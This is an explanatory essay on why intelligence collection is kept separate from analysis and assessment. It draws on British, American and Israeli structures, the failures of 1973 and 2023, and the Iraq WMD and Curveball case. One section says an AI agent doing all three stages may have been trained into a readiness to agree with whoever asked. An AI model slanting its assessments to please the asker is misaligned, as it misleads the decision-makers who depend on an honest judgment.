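# Why separating collection from judgment matters when AI systems assess threats

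## What are collection, analysis and assessment, and who does each?

Intelligence services tell governments about things that other people are trying to hide. *AI and Expertise* (Martin, 2026), a study published by the CIA, describes this work as delegation, in which decision-makers hand over "their senses and sense-making" to a service because no official can sit in on another country's deliberations or inspect its missiles in person. The senses are collection, the gathering of raw information from human sources, intercepts, images, sensors or open sources. Sense-making is judgment, which consists of analysis and assessment. Analysis works out what the collected information shows and how reliable it is. Assessment is the conclusion given to the decision-maker about what the threat is, how likely it is and how sure the assessor is.

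Many governments keep judgment at least partly separate from collection because whoever controls both might start from a mistaken belief, gather evidence that supports it, interpret everything else to fit it, and then report the belief as a finding. People disagree about how well separation prevents this, and the disagreement now extends to AI systems that can collect, analyze and assess in a single run.

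Governments sometimes have to work out whether a ship is carrying weapons parts. In October 2003, an intelligence operation run with the German and Italian authorities diverted the German-registered *BBC China* to Italy. The ship was carrying parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a factory in Malaysia to Libya. Now suppose there is another ship, and nobody yet knows whether it is carrying weapons parts.

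Collection might bring in several things nobody in the capital had the day before: a dock worker's story about guarded crates, an intercepted call in which a shipper and a buyer discuss "the machines", a satellite photograph of the quay, and the public cargo list. Any of it can be wrong from the start. The dock worker may never have been on that quay, or he may be inventing a story he expects the service to pay for. Even an honest report usually arrives second-hand, because the informant talks to a case officer, the official who handles him, and the case officer writes down what he understood. If neither man knows what a centrifuge looks like, the report will be less reliable than the source. The parts may also have been loaded at another port that nobody was watching, and nothing in the file would show it.

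Analysis compares the pieces of information. The cargo list describes dairy equipment, so an analyst checks whether the crates are the right size for it, whether the call and the photograph concern the same shipment, and whether the exporter has ever sold a milking machine. This work needs specialist knowledge, and expertise in a closely related subject can be worse than none. During the Second World War, Britain's main rocket expert declared that the object visible on German test stands could not be a rocket. He knew only rockets that burned solid powder, and a powder rocket of that size was impracticable. The V-2 ran on liquid fuel, a subject on which Britain had no expert. A more common mistake is double counting. Both the dock worker's account and the photograph show that there were crates, but neither shows what was inside, so their agreement is not evidence about whether the crates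 held centrifuges.

Assessment turns this into something a minister can use before the ship reaches port: the cargo is probably centrifuge parts, confidence is moderate, and the likely buyer is a particular government. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes such papers, likens analysis to fitting the pieces of a jigsaw together, and assessment to understanding the picture even when some pieces are missing. Assessors' expectations can affect how they fill those gaps. Someone who already believes in a smuggling network will fill them with smuggling, accept the reports that fit, and want more proof of the ones that don't. Assessors can also overstate their confidence as they redraft, changing "probably" to "is", and one who knows what the minister hopes to hear may lean that way without noticing.

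These stages overlap. One analyst often does analysis and assessment together, so it helps to have a single word for both. Source validation (testing whether a source is real, had access to what he reports and is telling the truth) is a form of judgment, but it mostly stays inside the collecting agency because only that agency knows who the dock worker is. Assessment also influences later collection. If the assessors have concluded that an exporter is harmless, nobody will photograph its next shipment, and the lack of photographs will seem to confirm their conclusion.

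### Britain, the United States and Israel

Britain gives these roles to different organisations and then brings them together in one committee. The government's booklet *National Intelligence Machinery* (2006) describes an arrangement that is still broadly in place, though several titles have changed. The Secret Intelligence Service, or MI6, collects abroad, largely from human sources. GCHQ intercepts communications. Both evaluate their own material and send it out mainly as single-source reports. In 2006, Cabinet Office staff on loan from various departments combined these reports with diplomatic and public material into draft assessments. The Joint Intelligence Organisation now does most of that drafting. Experts from across government went through the drafts before they reached the Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of senior officials that reviews and endorses them. In the case of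 the ship, MI6 would supply the dock worker's account and GCHQ the telephone call, and people who had collected neither would write the assessment.

The separation is only partial. According to the booklet, the heads of the collecting agencies sit on the committee that agrees the assessments. The same committee draws up the collection priorities each year for ministers to approve, so the assessors have a large say in what the collectors look for. MI5, the domestic security service, itself gathers, analyses and assesses intelligence, and the defence ministry's intelligence staff, mainly an assessing body, also does some collecting. At the time of the Iraq war, the committee gave ministers one agreed text, which could include alternative readings where the evidence was thin but did not record which members favoured which.

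The United States spreads judgment much more widely. Lynch (2026), in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings*, cites NBC News's count of 18 agencies under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which was created in the reforms after the September 2001 attacks. Most of these agencies have their own analysts. *Analysis* (2005), a chapter in the report of the presidential commission on American intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, describes how they divide the work. The National Security Agency's analysts specialise in intercepted signals, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's in imagery and maps, and the Energy Department's in nuclear technology. Units in the Defense and State Departments serve their own officials. In the ship example, one group would study the call, another would study the photograph, and a third would say whether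 the parts fit a centrifuge.

The commission considered this division vital. The division gives the government competing analysts, two or more teams that assess the same question separately, so that a decision-maker can see where they differ. But the commission also found serious drawbacks. Analysts were often unaware of similar work in other agencies and had no formal forum for learning about it. Agencies kept important reports from one another's analysts, and too many analysts did not understand how collection worked. The commission recommended more collaboration, under managers who would still present rival views to policymakers. It also wanted the gaps in analysts' knowledge to determine what agencies collect, which is sensible but means that the information analysts assess again depends on their earlier judgments.

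The CIA separates collection and analysis by department. Its Directorate of Operations recruits and runs human sources, and its Directorate of Analysis interprets what comes in from them and from elsewhere. CIA's *Who we are and what we do*, a briefing for classrooms, explains that the agency breaks a large task into pieces, gives each to the team with the right expertise, and then puts the results together. Both directorates answer to the same director, though, and the agency also has mission centers where, according to CIA material on its offices, operational and analytic staff work together on a single problem. An analyst who works near the case officer can ask how the dock worker came to be on the quay, but may also come to share the case officer's stake in the dock worker being right.

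With so many separate judges, somebody has to compare their conclusions. The National Intelligence Council does this, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes it as the most authoritative American analysis unit. It writes in-depth reports using information from several agencies, and most of its staff have been career officers on loan from them. In June 2026, the newspaper reported that the council appeared to be a casualty of cuts in the intelligence director's office. By July, it reported that the office had let 200 people go and that the official who oversaw the council was on administrative leave. The new director, Jay Clayton, has since been asking some of the staff on loan to come back, but the CIA is reluctant to supply analysts, according to Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026). In late 2026, the American system still has plenty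 of separate opinions but less capacity to compare them.

Israel, by contrast, relies mainly on one body, military intelligence, known as Aman. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) calls the country's division of labour rather unique among liberal democracies. Israel has neither a joint committee like Britain's nor a national director like the American one. Aman traditionally acts as "national estimator": it has the largest strategic analysis unit and leads the yearly discussions of the national estimate with the government. The central collection unit, 8200, is also part of the military. The foreign service, Mossad, and the domestic service, Shin Bet, concentrate on operations, although both do some strategic analysis, as does the foreign ministry. Aman remains dominant in resources and influence, but its control over assessment has weakened in recent decades.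 Before the 1973 war it alone had the mandate to assess Egypt and Syria, whereas more recently it shared responsibility for assessing Gaza with Shin Bet.

Defenders of the arrangement argue that Israel's most pressing threats are military and close by, so the army is the natural body to assess them. Shmuel Even and Amos Granit, two former Aman officers whom Roll cites, add that moving the work to a civilian body would cost a lot. But Israeli commissions have repeatedly objected since 1963 that when one agency is so dominant, rival assessments do not get a proper hearing. Roll doubts that military officers and military culture suit strategic intelligence, though he does not call for replacing Aman. Under this arrangement, if the ship were bound for one of Israel's enemies, a single chain of command could intercept the call, interpret it and warn the cabinet.

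### What exactly is separate?

Collection and judgment are organisationally separate when different bodies, each with its own chief, carry them out, as MI6 and the Joint Intelligence Organisation do. No single chief can then dictate the answer at every stage. This is the only kind of separation an organisation chart shows, and it may be the least important. Putting assessors in a different organisation does not guarantee that they will examine the dock worker's story afresh.

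Separating collection from judgment requires different people to do each. Whoever recruited the dock worker should not also decide what his story is worth. A single agency can achieve this separation, as the CIA does between its directorates. Using two agencies doesn't guarantee it, because officers on loan may bring their home agency's view with them, or the same officials may sit on both bodies.

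Separation of evidence concerns whether the judges rely on different sources. Ten agencies that have read only the dock worker's report have one piece of evidence between them, however independent their staff. One analyst with the report, the photograph and a customs officer's inspection of the crates has three pieces. Too much separation of this kind also does damage, because if each agency guards its sources closely enough, nobody can notice that two of the reports came from the same man.

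Incentives are separate when the people who judge gain nothing by favouring one answer over another. A case officer's career may depend on his source being good. A unit inside a defence ministry depends on the defence budget and has a reason to avoid conclusions that embarrass the ministry. An analyst in any agency who fears for his job has a reason to write what his superiors like.

People who call an assessment "independent" seldom say which of these they mean. Suppose a second agency reviews the warning about the ship. Its staff are different, but they have read the same informant's report, and their chief, like the first agency's, would be blamed for letting a real shipment through and hardly blamed for a false alarm. The second review is independent in organisation but not in evidence or incentives, and in those two respects the government still has only one opinion.

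### When one system does all three

A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can answer questions and summarise documents. It is first trained to predict the next piece of text, then trained further to follow instructions. Its answers draw on patterns fixed during training, so by itself it has no information about a ship that sailed this morning. Retrieval can supply some. A program searches a store of documents, or the internet, and adds the passages it finds to the text the model works from. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model produces a command, such as a search or a request for an image, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model writes its answer.

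Given the question about the ship, an agent with the right tools could look up the vessel's movements, fetch the cargo list, translate the call, describe the photograph and write a two-page paper with a probability at the top. The searching is collection, the interpreting is analysis and the paper is an assessment. This is a fused pipeline, in which one body or AI system does all three without an independent check between them. In one respect it is more tightly fused than Aman has ever been, because an intelligence service with all three roles still employs different officers to listen to the calls and to write the estimate, and those officers can disagree. In a simple agent, the same trained model picks the search terms, selects the results that matter and words the conclusion. The model has no career to protect, which removes some of the human incentives, but its training may have left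 it with tendencies that have similar effects, such as a readiness to agree with whoever asked the question.

The problem comes up both when an AI system assesses an outside threat, such as a ship, an army or a group of hackers, and when people assess whether an AI system is itself a threat. In the second case, a developer's staff test a new model (collection), work out what the results show (analysis), and tell their managers or a government how dangerous the model is (assessment). If they all work for the company that hopes to sell the model, collection and judgment are not separated by organisation or by incentive, even if every judge is human.

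## What happened when one Israeli agency held all three roles?

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together at about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973, which was Yom Kippur, the Jewish day of atonement. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai, which Israel had captured in 1967, while Syrian forces attacked in the north. Israel had the military advantage by the time the fighting stopped 19 days later, but it had lost more than 2,600 soldiers, and some of its leaders had feared for the country's survival.

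Israel needed early warning because it could not afford a large standing army. A small regular force had to hold the borders until reservists could leave their jobs and join their units. Oren (2022) writes in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* that complacency could bring disaster, but repeated false alarms would also have been unbearable. Aman, the military intelligence directorate, had to tell a real threat from a false one. Its director, Eli Zeira, had assured the army that he would see a full-scale war coming in time for an orderly call-up. The state inquiry into the war, the Agranat Commission (1974), found no grounds for such an absolute promise. But the army had relied on it, and had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone.

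Aman ran the main interception unit, analysed what came in and wrote the only national assessment. It did not control all collection. The Mossad had its own spies abroad, including a very well-placed Egyptian, Ashraf Marwan, but it had no formal responsibility for judging what their reports meant.

### The belief about Egypt

Aman believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. Israelis later called this belief "the conception". Egypt did not have that air power in 1973, so Aman thought war very unlikely.

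The belief had probably once been right. It rested on good intelligence about how Egypt's leaders saw their own weakness, and earlier scares that came to nothing seemed to confirm it. But in 1972, President Anwar Sadat changed his plans to a limited attack that would take some territory across the canal and force a negotiation over the rest. For that he needed anti-aircraft missiles to protect his troops, and Egypt had already moved those up to the canal in August 1970.

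Zvi Zamir (2016), who headed the Mossad during the war, argues in *Intelligence in the Prime Minister's Bureau* that Israel knew the facts about the missiles but drew the wrong conclusion, treating the missiles as a problem for another limited war of attrition. Aman's previous director had judged that Egypt might stage a massive crossing if the balance in the air changed, but Aman did not give his view prominence in its overall assessment. Zamir also says he passed on information about Sadat's new strategy, but Zeira denied this.

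The warnings became more pressing in late September. On the 25th, King Hussein of Jordan secretly met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, and told her that Syrian forces were in position to attack. By early October the Egyptian and Syrian armies stood along both fronts in unprecedented numbers. Aman explained the Syrian build-up as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise like those Egypt had held before. The head of naval intelligence disagreed, but his view never reached Aman's leaders. *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?* (Oren, 2022) recounts that he saw unusual movements of Egyptian ships and sent the fleet a war warning with the navy chief's approval.

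On the night of 4 October, Aman intercepted news that the Soviet Union was evacuating its advisers' families from Syria. Zeira later testified that this troubled him because he could not clearly explain it, but he kept the assessment. On Friday 5 October Aman's confidence began to waver, yet its summary still gave war a "low probability", or even lower than low. That night Marwan met Zamir in London and warned him of the attack. At about half past four on Saturday morning, Zeira notified the army that war would begin at six in the evening, but it began at two in the afternoon.

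Most of this evidence fitted an exercise about as well as an attack. An army rehearsing a canal crossing also brings up troops and equipment, so more reports of them could not settle the question, and anyone who began by thinking war very unlikely could go on thinking so without making an obvious mistake. The evacuated families were harder to explain as part of an exercise. Hearing what the Egyptians were saying to one another might have settled the matter.

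### The listening devices

Israel had a way of doing that. Much about it is still secret, but published accounts describe battery-operated devices hidden inside Egypt that could pick up intimate Egyptian communications. In 1972 the commander of Aman's interception unit, Yoel Ben-Porat, assured Meir that the devices would give warning of an attack. Zeira told the Agranat Commission that these sources were his insurance in case the analysts were wrong, because he expected to learn from them if his theory was false.

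Historians and former intelligence officers contend that Zeira refused to switch the devices on when it would have helped. They say he thought an attack was not close and did not want to risk the devices needlessly, so Aman ran them for only a few hours, several days before the war, and heard nothing unusual. Zeira disputes this. Either way, Israel's leaders took the lack of unusual intercepts as one more reason to believe that Egypt was not about to attack.

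If the critics are right, Aman's assessment led it to collect less, and the resulting lack of warning signs then supported the assessment. This loop can form wherever assessors steer collection. The Agranat Commission made a guarded version of the same criticism. It found that Zeira's attachment to the conception had led him to show "exaggerated caution" and not take further measures that might have revealed important information. In 1973 Zeira controlled the devices that were supposed to test his own theory, but such a safeguard works only if someone other than the assessor can decide when to use it.

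### One research department

The commission held Zeira and the head of his research department primarily responsible for the mistaken assessments. It also faulted the structure, because Aman's research department was "the only body in the country" doing intelligence research, and its evaluation was the only one that reached the chief of staff, the defence minister, the prime minister and the cabinet.

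Many people disagreed with that evaluation, including the intelligence officer of the army's Northern Command, a junior officer in Southern Command, the head of Aman's own Syrian branch, and Ben-Porat, who ran the interceptions. None of them managed to change it. Some of the dissenters saw less secret material than the research department did, which may have helped them. The navy and Northern Command judged the ships and tanks in front of them and did not depend on prized sources whose silence seemed reassuring.

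Zamir adds that the defence minister's forum, where the main discussions took place, excluded anyone with a different assessment, including the Mossad. Leaders also received critical reports only with the research department's commentary, which, he writes, often "robbed them of their meaning". Zamir is not neutral, since his agency lost that contest, but the commission's finding supports him on the main point.

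The Mossad's separate line to the prime minister did eventually work. Marwan's report led the government to mobilise while Aman's leaders were still unsure that war was coming, but it came only hours before the attack. A second channel can also lead people to wait for it. Shlomo Gazit, who replaced Zeira, thought Israel's leaders had become so dependent on Marwan that they would not believe in a war until he announced one.

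### What Israel changed

Roll, whose 2025 study described Aman's role as national estimator, lists four changes the commission wanted. The prime minister would have an intelligence adviser from outside the army. A stronger research unit at the foreign ministry would take over political and diplomatic analysis. The Mossad would have its own research unit, and Aman would confine itself to military questions.

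These ideas were older than the war. Yigael Yadin, a former chief of staff, had proposed rival research units in a 1963 review that governments largely ignored. He then sat on the Agranat Commission, where, according to Oren, he pushed his pet project again. Yadin may have foreseen the failure, or he may have joined the commission already knowing what remedy he wanted. Either way, the commission's recommendations are weaker evidence about the cause of the failure than if its members had reached them only by studying the war.

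The Mossad got its research unit, and the foreign ministry's grew stronger for a few years, but the other proposals mostly failed. Zamir, whose memoir Roll cites, blamed Aman's refusal to give up its position and a quarrel among politicians. He said the foreign and defence ministers did not want the prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, to gain so much authority over intelligence, and Rabin did not think the matter worth a fight. Three more official panels examined the arrangement after 2000. One proposed giving political intelligence to the Mossad and another proposed an intelligence staff for the prime minister, but Aman kept responsibility for national intelligence estimates.

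Gazit created a review department inside Aman to argue against the prevailing assessment. Israelis call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly that the opposite is more likely. Since the mid-1980s its head has reported directly to Aman's director, and by 2023 the department was reviewing Aman's working methods as well as its conclusions.

A former deputy foreign minister, writing in The Jerusalem Post in 2026, argues that the unit had steadily weakened. Its head depended for promotion on the officer whose work he criticised. It stayed small while the interception unit, by then called Unit 8200, grew enormously. It had too few people to read the raw intelligence, so it relied mainly on summaries and finished reports. The analysts it was supposed to challenge had already selected and interpreted the evidence in them.

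The shock of 1973 also led some assessors to say too much. When there were signs that Syria might attack again, Gazit gave the defence minister what Oren describes as 18 options. Nobody could later accuse him of missing the right one, but the list was too long to be of much use to the minister.

### Gaza, 2023

Hamas, the Palestinian movement that had ruled Gaza since 2007, attacked southern Israel on the morning of 7 October 2023. Around 5,000 attackers crossed the border and killed more than 1,160 people that day, according to army investigations that Zitun describes in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. They also took hostages into Gaza.

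Public knowledge of the intelligence failure comes largely from the army and its leaks. The army published its main investigations in February 2025. A panel under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, later reviewed the quality of those investigations, and another under retired general Roni Numa has been studying how the army handled Hamas's attack plan. Neither panel replaces a state commission like Agranat's. *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) reported that Israel still had no such commission at the third anniversary of the attack. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff at the time of the attack, called for one again weeks later, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former IDF chief*. For now, the army has gathered most of the evidence about its own failure, interpreted it and announced the conclusions.

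The belief this time was that Hamas, though hostile, was deterred and preferred governing Gaza to fighting a war. But Israeli intelligence had obtained an outline of Hamas's invasion plan in 2018, which it named "Jericho Wall", and a much more detailed version in the spring of 2022. The plan was to overrun the Gaza Division, the army formation guarding the border, and attack the bases and communities behind it. This was a far larger attack than the army's most extreme scenario for a surprise attack, which, Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports, involved several dozen attackers at six to eight points.

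Most senior officers who discussed the plan decided that it was a guide to the forces Hamas hoped to build. In July 2022 the head of the army's operations division, Yaron Finkelman, ordered preparations for a war along the lines of the plan, but no action followed. That November, Southern Command devoted one page of a roughly 60-page document to the possibility of a large above-ground assault, which it called a "raid". Halevi had previously headed both Aman and Southern Command, yet he did not learn of the plan until after the war had begun. Some officers who examined the plan in 2023 did not know that Israel had found its core in 2018, so they could not see that Hamas had been developing it for at least five years. That length of time suggests that the plan was more than a passing ambition.

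The belief also shaped collection. A year before the attack, Unit 8200 stopped listening to Hamas fighters' hand-held radios because it saw this as a waste of effort, according to *How years of Israeli failures on Hamas led to a devastating attack*, a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* adds that the unit's policy was to follow senior Hamas leaders and not to actively watch lower-ranking commanders. This made sense if war could come only from a decision by leaders Aman thought it understood. Roll notes that Southern Command's intelligence officer warned in May 2023 that the unit was putting too little effort into Gaza, but nobody fixed this.

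Some units also expected software to do part of the listening. In remarks reported in Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026), Numa said he was shocked to discover that "very serious people" had believed a speech-to-text program could replace Arabic specialists. He objected that the program supplies only the words, while a specialist understands the culture and can interpret what he hears.

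The Turgeman panel nevertheless found that the available intelligence could and should have led to an alert, according to its official summary, quoted in JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. It did not attribute the surprise to a lack of information. Both findings can be true. Israel had the plan and had seen Hamas train for it, which was enough to show that the danger was real. Intelligence from the radios and the junior commanders might have shown when the attack was coming.

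### Who warned

The best-documented warnings came from a noncommissioned officer in Unit 8200, whom reports identify only by an initial. Lawfare reports that over six months she wrote three warnings about Hamas exercises that simulated raids on civilian and military targets. She argued that Hamas had already practised the plan. The Gaza Division's intelligence officer called it a "completely imaginary scenario", according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* (October 2026). When she contacted the division again in late September, he put off the discussion until after Sukkot, and Hamas attacked the morning after the holiday ended.

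Only two or three relatively junior people in Aman insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan, according to testimony to the Numa panel reported by Ynetnews. Soldiers watching the border also reported suspicious activity, including attempts to knock out security cameras. But one of the army's central investigations concluded that nobody, even at the lowest level, had detected any sign of the event in advance. That conclusion fits with the sergeant's warnings only if "the event" means an attack on that morning. It fits less well with Hebrew media reports, summarised in JNS's *IDF unit sent dramatic warning before Oct. 7*, that no one read a warning from Unit 8200 the day before that should have put the whole sector on high alert.

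The devil's advocate unit also did its job. Its head warned four times in the three weeks before the attack that Hamas might soon start a confrontation, and in late September he wrote twice to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government. These details come from a Channel 12 broadcast reported in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. The recipients had at most a few weeks to act and did not act in time. The letters may have been easier to discount because they came from an office that existed to disagree (experiments on devil's advocacy, discussed later, bear on this).

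The army had also set up "red teams" in those last weeks to re-examine its assumptions about Hamas. At the end of September, they largely agreed with the prevailing view that Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, was acting pragmatically and did not want escalation. Israel's other official challengers had disagreed with this mistaken view but failed to change it.

On the night before the October 7 attack, Hamas fighters activated Israeli SIM cards in far larger numbers than before. Earlier activations had turned out to be training, and *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (Israel Hayom, 2024) describes training as the working assumption in the early hours. Finkelman, who led Southern Command by the time of the attack, had concluded in 2022 that Hamas could achieve surprise only if Israel mistook its preparations for a drill or for a reaction to a threat from Israel. At three in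 the morning on October 7, he reportedly offered those same two explanations. Aman had given almost exactly the same explanations for the Egyptian and Syrian build-ups in 1973.

### Why the other agencies did not correct the error

By 2023 Aman shared responsibility for assessing Gaza with Shin Bet, which had its own sources and answered to the prime minister. Shin Bet's review found that it too had largely misread the signals, and that its collection in Gaza had been deficient for years. Its officers spent the night of 6 October watching unusual activity there and at first assumed it was an exercise. The agency's head grew worried enough to tell the generals that a small attack was possible, but the actual attack was far larger.

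Aman and Shin Bet had similar gaps in their evidence and the same idea about Hamas. Roll argues that this idea came to a considerable extent from the politicians. Israel's leaders saw Hamas as a tolerable ruler that would keep Gaza in relative order, and as an argument against negotiating with a divided Palestinian leadership. An assessor who concluded that Hamas was preparing for war would have been telling the government that its policy had failed. There is no proof that this stopped anyone from writing it, but it gave both agencies the same reason to hesitate.

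The army's investigators also faulted Aman's officers for preferring harmony to debate and looking for explanations that fitted the prevailing story, according to Zitun in *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*. Uri Bar-Joseph, a leading historian of the 1973 failure, thinks the problem was worse in 2023. He told Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, that many people inside Aman had seen the danger in 1973 but Zeira ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. A second research department is a good remedy when a chief ignores dissenters, but it helps less when few people dissent.

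The two failures also led to contradictory lessons. In 2013 Amos Yadlin, a former Aman director, complained that the 1973 failure had left analysts so afraid of misjudging intentions that they concentrated on an enemy's capabilities. After the Hamas attack, the army's investigators found that analysts had concentrated on Hamas's intentions and neglected its capabilities.

### Were the politicians to blame?

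Oren rejects the view that intelligence officers misled innocent ministers. He argues that memoirs and declassified documents show that the Agranat Commission was strongly biased in favour of Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan. Both were confident that the army could repel an invasion, and with an election three weeks away they thought acting on the warnings would do more harm than waiting. A Mossad assessment that raised the probability of war from low to medium would not necessarily have changed their minds. The commission heard about King Hussein's warning in closed testimony, but the public learned of it only 15 years later. Zeira complained that Meir had kept her secret diplomatic contacts with Egypt from him, leaving him to assess Sadat's intentions without important evidence.

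Some of this is convincing. Dayan told colleagues three days before the war that he was not worried about an Egyptian attack, because the canal was a serious obstacle and Israel proper lay far behind it. That was his own military judgment, and he did not need Aman for it. Oren's claims about the commission's motives are much harder to test, such as his claim that Yadin went easy on Meir because he wanted a place in her cabinet. It is also hard to know what ministers would have done with a different assessment, since they never received one. Their response to Marwan's warning suggests that they could move quickly once they believed it, as Meir ordered full mobilisation that morning.

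The evidence about politicians is thinner for 2023 because nobody has investigated them as thoroughly as the army has investigated itself. The army says Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ordered it three months before the attack to concentrate on Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank and to calm the Gaza front. Ynetnews reports that information about the attack plan first reached him in 2018. The Numa panel cannot examine either matter because its mandate covers only military officials.

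### Pluralism on paper

Seven years before the Hamas attack, Zamir warned that Israel's reforms had changed less than they appeared to. Ministers by then heard from Aman, the Mossad and Shin Bet, which he called a substantive advance. But the agencies only exchanged finished assessments. He called this "pluralism on paper" because nobody made them debate the same reports in front of decision-makers.

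His example was Gaza, where Aman and Shin Bet knew before the 2014 war of more than 30 tunnels, many of them intended for attacks inside Israel. Yet most cabinet ministers learned of the threat only on the eve of the fighting. Shin Bet argued afterwards that Hamas had meant to start a war that July. Aman's officials replied that Hamas had no interest in a strategic conflict, and that the tunnels were not evidence of a plan to start a war at that time. Nine years later, Aman still did not take preparations for an attack as a sign that Hamas intended to attack, and by then Shin Bet largely shared its view of Hamas.

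Zamir proposed a "Pluralistic Desk" of seven or eight senior people from the different agencies. They would work for the prime minister, no longer answer to their former agencies, and read the important raw reports themselves. He thought such a desk might have avoided the vast majority of the intelligence failures of 2014. It might well have got the tunnels onto the cabinet's agenda, since the agencies had the facts but failed to communicate them. It seems less likely to have helped against the attack of 2023, because nearly all the agencies its members would have come from believed Hamas was deterred. Its best chance would have been for a member to read the sergeant's warnings before the Gaza Division's intelligence officer dismissed them.

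Roll reopens the question of who should give strategic warning. He thinks Aman has kept its role mainly because of inertia, its own opposition to change and politicians' lack of interest. He wants a future commission to examine how collection and analysis are linked, as well as who should be the national estimator. He also thinks the years of misunderstanding Hamas and the failure to react on the last night need different structural remedies. A rival research department might have challenged the belief that Hamas was deterred, but it would have been little help at three in the morning, when officers had a few hours to decide whether the SIM cards meant an exercise.

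Hanan Shai, a reserve colonel, draws the more drastic lesson that Israel should rely less on warning and be able to win even when warning fails. Roll thinks it is premature to give up on strategic intelligence. Still, the army had no adequate plan in 1973 for fighting without warning, the air force had none in 2023 for repelling a mass ground assault, and dividing Aman would not have supplied either plan.

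### How much did concentration matter?

The 1973 case is good evidence of how concentrating the three roles does harm. People inside and outside Aman reached a better answer but had no regular way to put it before the cabinet, and Zeira may have left his best source switched off because he was so confident in his assessment. The case is weaker evidence of how much harm the concentration did, because the failure had other possible causes. Zeira was unusually sure of himself, and his predecessor had tolerated disagreement better in the same job, under the same monopoly. Egypt also worked hard to deceive Israel, and Israel's leaders had their own reasons for waiting.

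In 2023 judgment was less concentrated and the result was at least as bad, so this kind of failure can happen without a monopoly on assessment. Supporters of the Agranat reforms can fairly reply that Israel never carried out most of them. Aman still had the most analysts and influence, and still ran the main interception unit. Shin Bet was also a poor test of separation, because it both collected intelligence and judged it.

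People also study these two cases because they ended in disaster. Nobody has counted how often the same arrangement led to correct assessments. Aman apparently judged the scares before 1973 correctly, and Roll credits Israeli intelligence with some astonishing successes since October 2023, when its basic structure was still the same. Studying a country that already had separate agencies when its leaders held an equally strong belief about an enemy would help distinguish the effect of concentration from the effect of a widely shared belief.

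## Why did separate agencies make the same mistake about Iraq's weapons?

In 2002 the United States had more than a dozen intelligence agencies rather than a single national estimator like Aman, and agencies that disagreed with a joint paper could write their dissent into it. That September, a senator asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons. The CIA, the State and Energy Departments, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the agencies for intercepts and imagery, and the armed services' intelligence branches all took part, and most of them made the same mistakes.

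American agencies answered with a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of paper they write together. These estimates normally take several months, but this one took about three weeks. Most agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and could have a bomb by the end of the decade. They had high confidence that it already had biological and chemical weapons, with probably 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents. Most also thought Iraq was developing small drones, probably to spread biological agents.

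After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for these weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks in the early 1990s and had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme since 1991. The agencies had been right that some of Iraq's missiles exceeded the range the United Nations allowed. But in the letter that opens its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the WMD Commission wrote that they had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

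### Curveball

The claim about biological weapons depended mainly on one man. From early 2000, an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum told Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants to evade inspectors. American officials knew him as Curveball. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the commission's report, describes how American agencies handled his claims, though it refers to the BND only as a foreign liaison service.

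The BND would not let the Americans question Curveball, claiming that he refused to speak to them. Its own officers questioned him, and it passed what he said to Defense HUMINT, the DIA's human intelligence branch, which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

Defense HUMINT should have tried to validate Curveball, but its officers considered themselves just a "conduit". They thought a source was validated if analysts believed his reports. Analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons intelligence, checked the reports and found them detailed, technically plausible and consistent with earlier intelligence. Because a plausible story can still be false, somebody also needed to find out whether Curveball had worked where he said, what he wanted, and whether a hostile service controlled him. The CIA's operations officers routinely attempt these checks,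 even with sources they cannot meet.

There were early reasons to doubt Curveball. In May 2000 a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA met him for a medical evaluation, to check his claim that he had been present at a deadly biological accident. The evaluation was inconclusive, but Curveball had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English. The BND had said he spoke none. By early 2001 the BND was calling him "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002 another allied service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it was inclined to believe much of his reporting. Satellite images also showed a wall across the route that he said the mobile plants used.

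WINPAC's biological weapons analysts knew about all of these problems but still believed Curveball. They suggested that the wall might be a temporary structure built to deceive satellites. Analysts outside the CIA did not receive the operational messages about his behaviour, so they had less reason to question him.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) criticized this secrecy more broadly. The committee found that the CIA had abused its unique position in several significant instances, and that its operations side had withheld important information about human sources from analysts who needed it. In Curveball's case, this happened to analysts at other agencies. Inside the CIA, however, operations officers did share their doubts with WINPAC, which was not persuaded.

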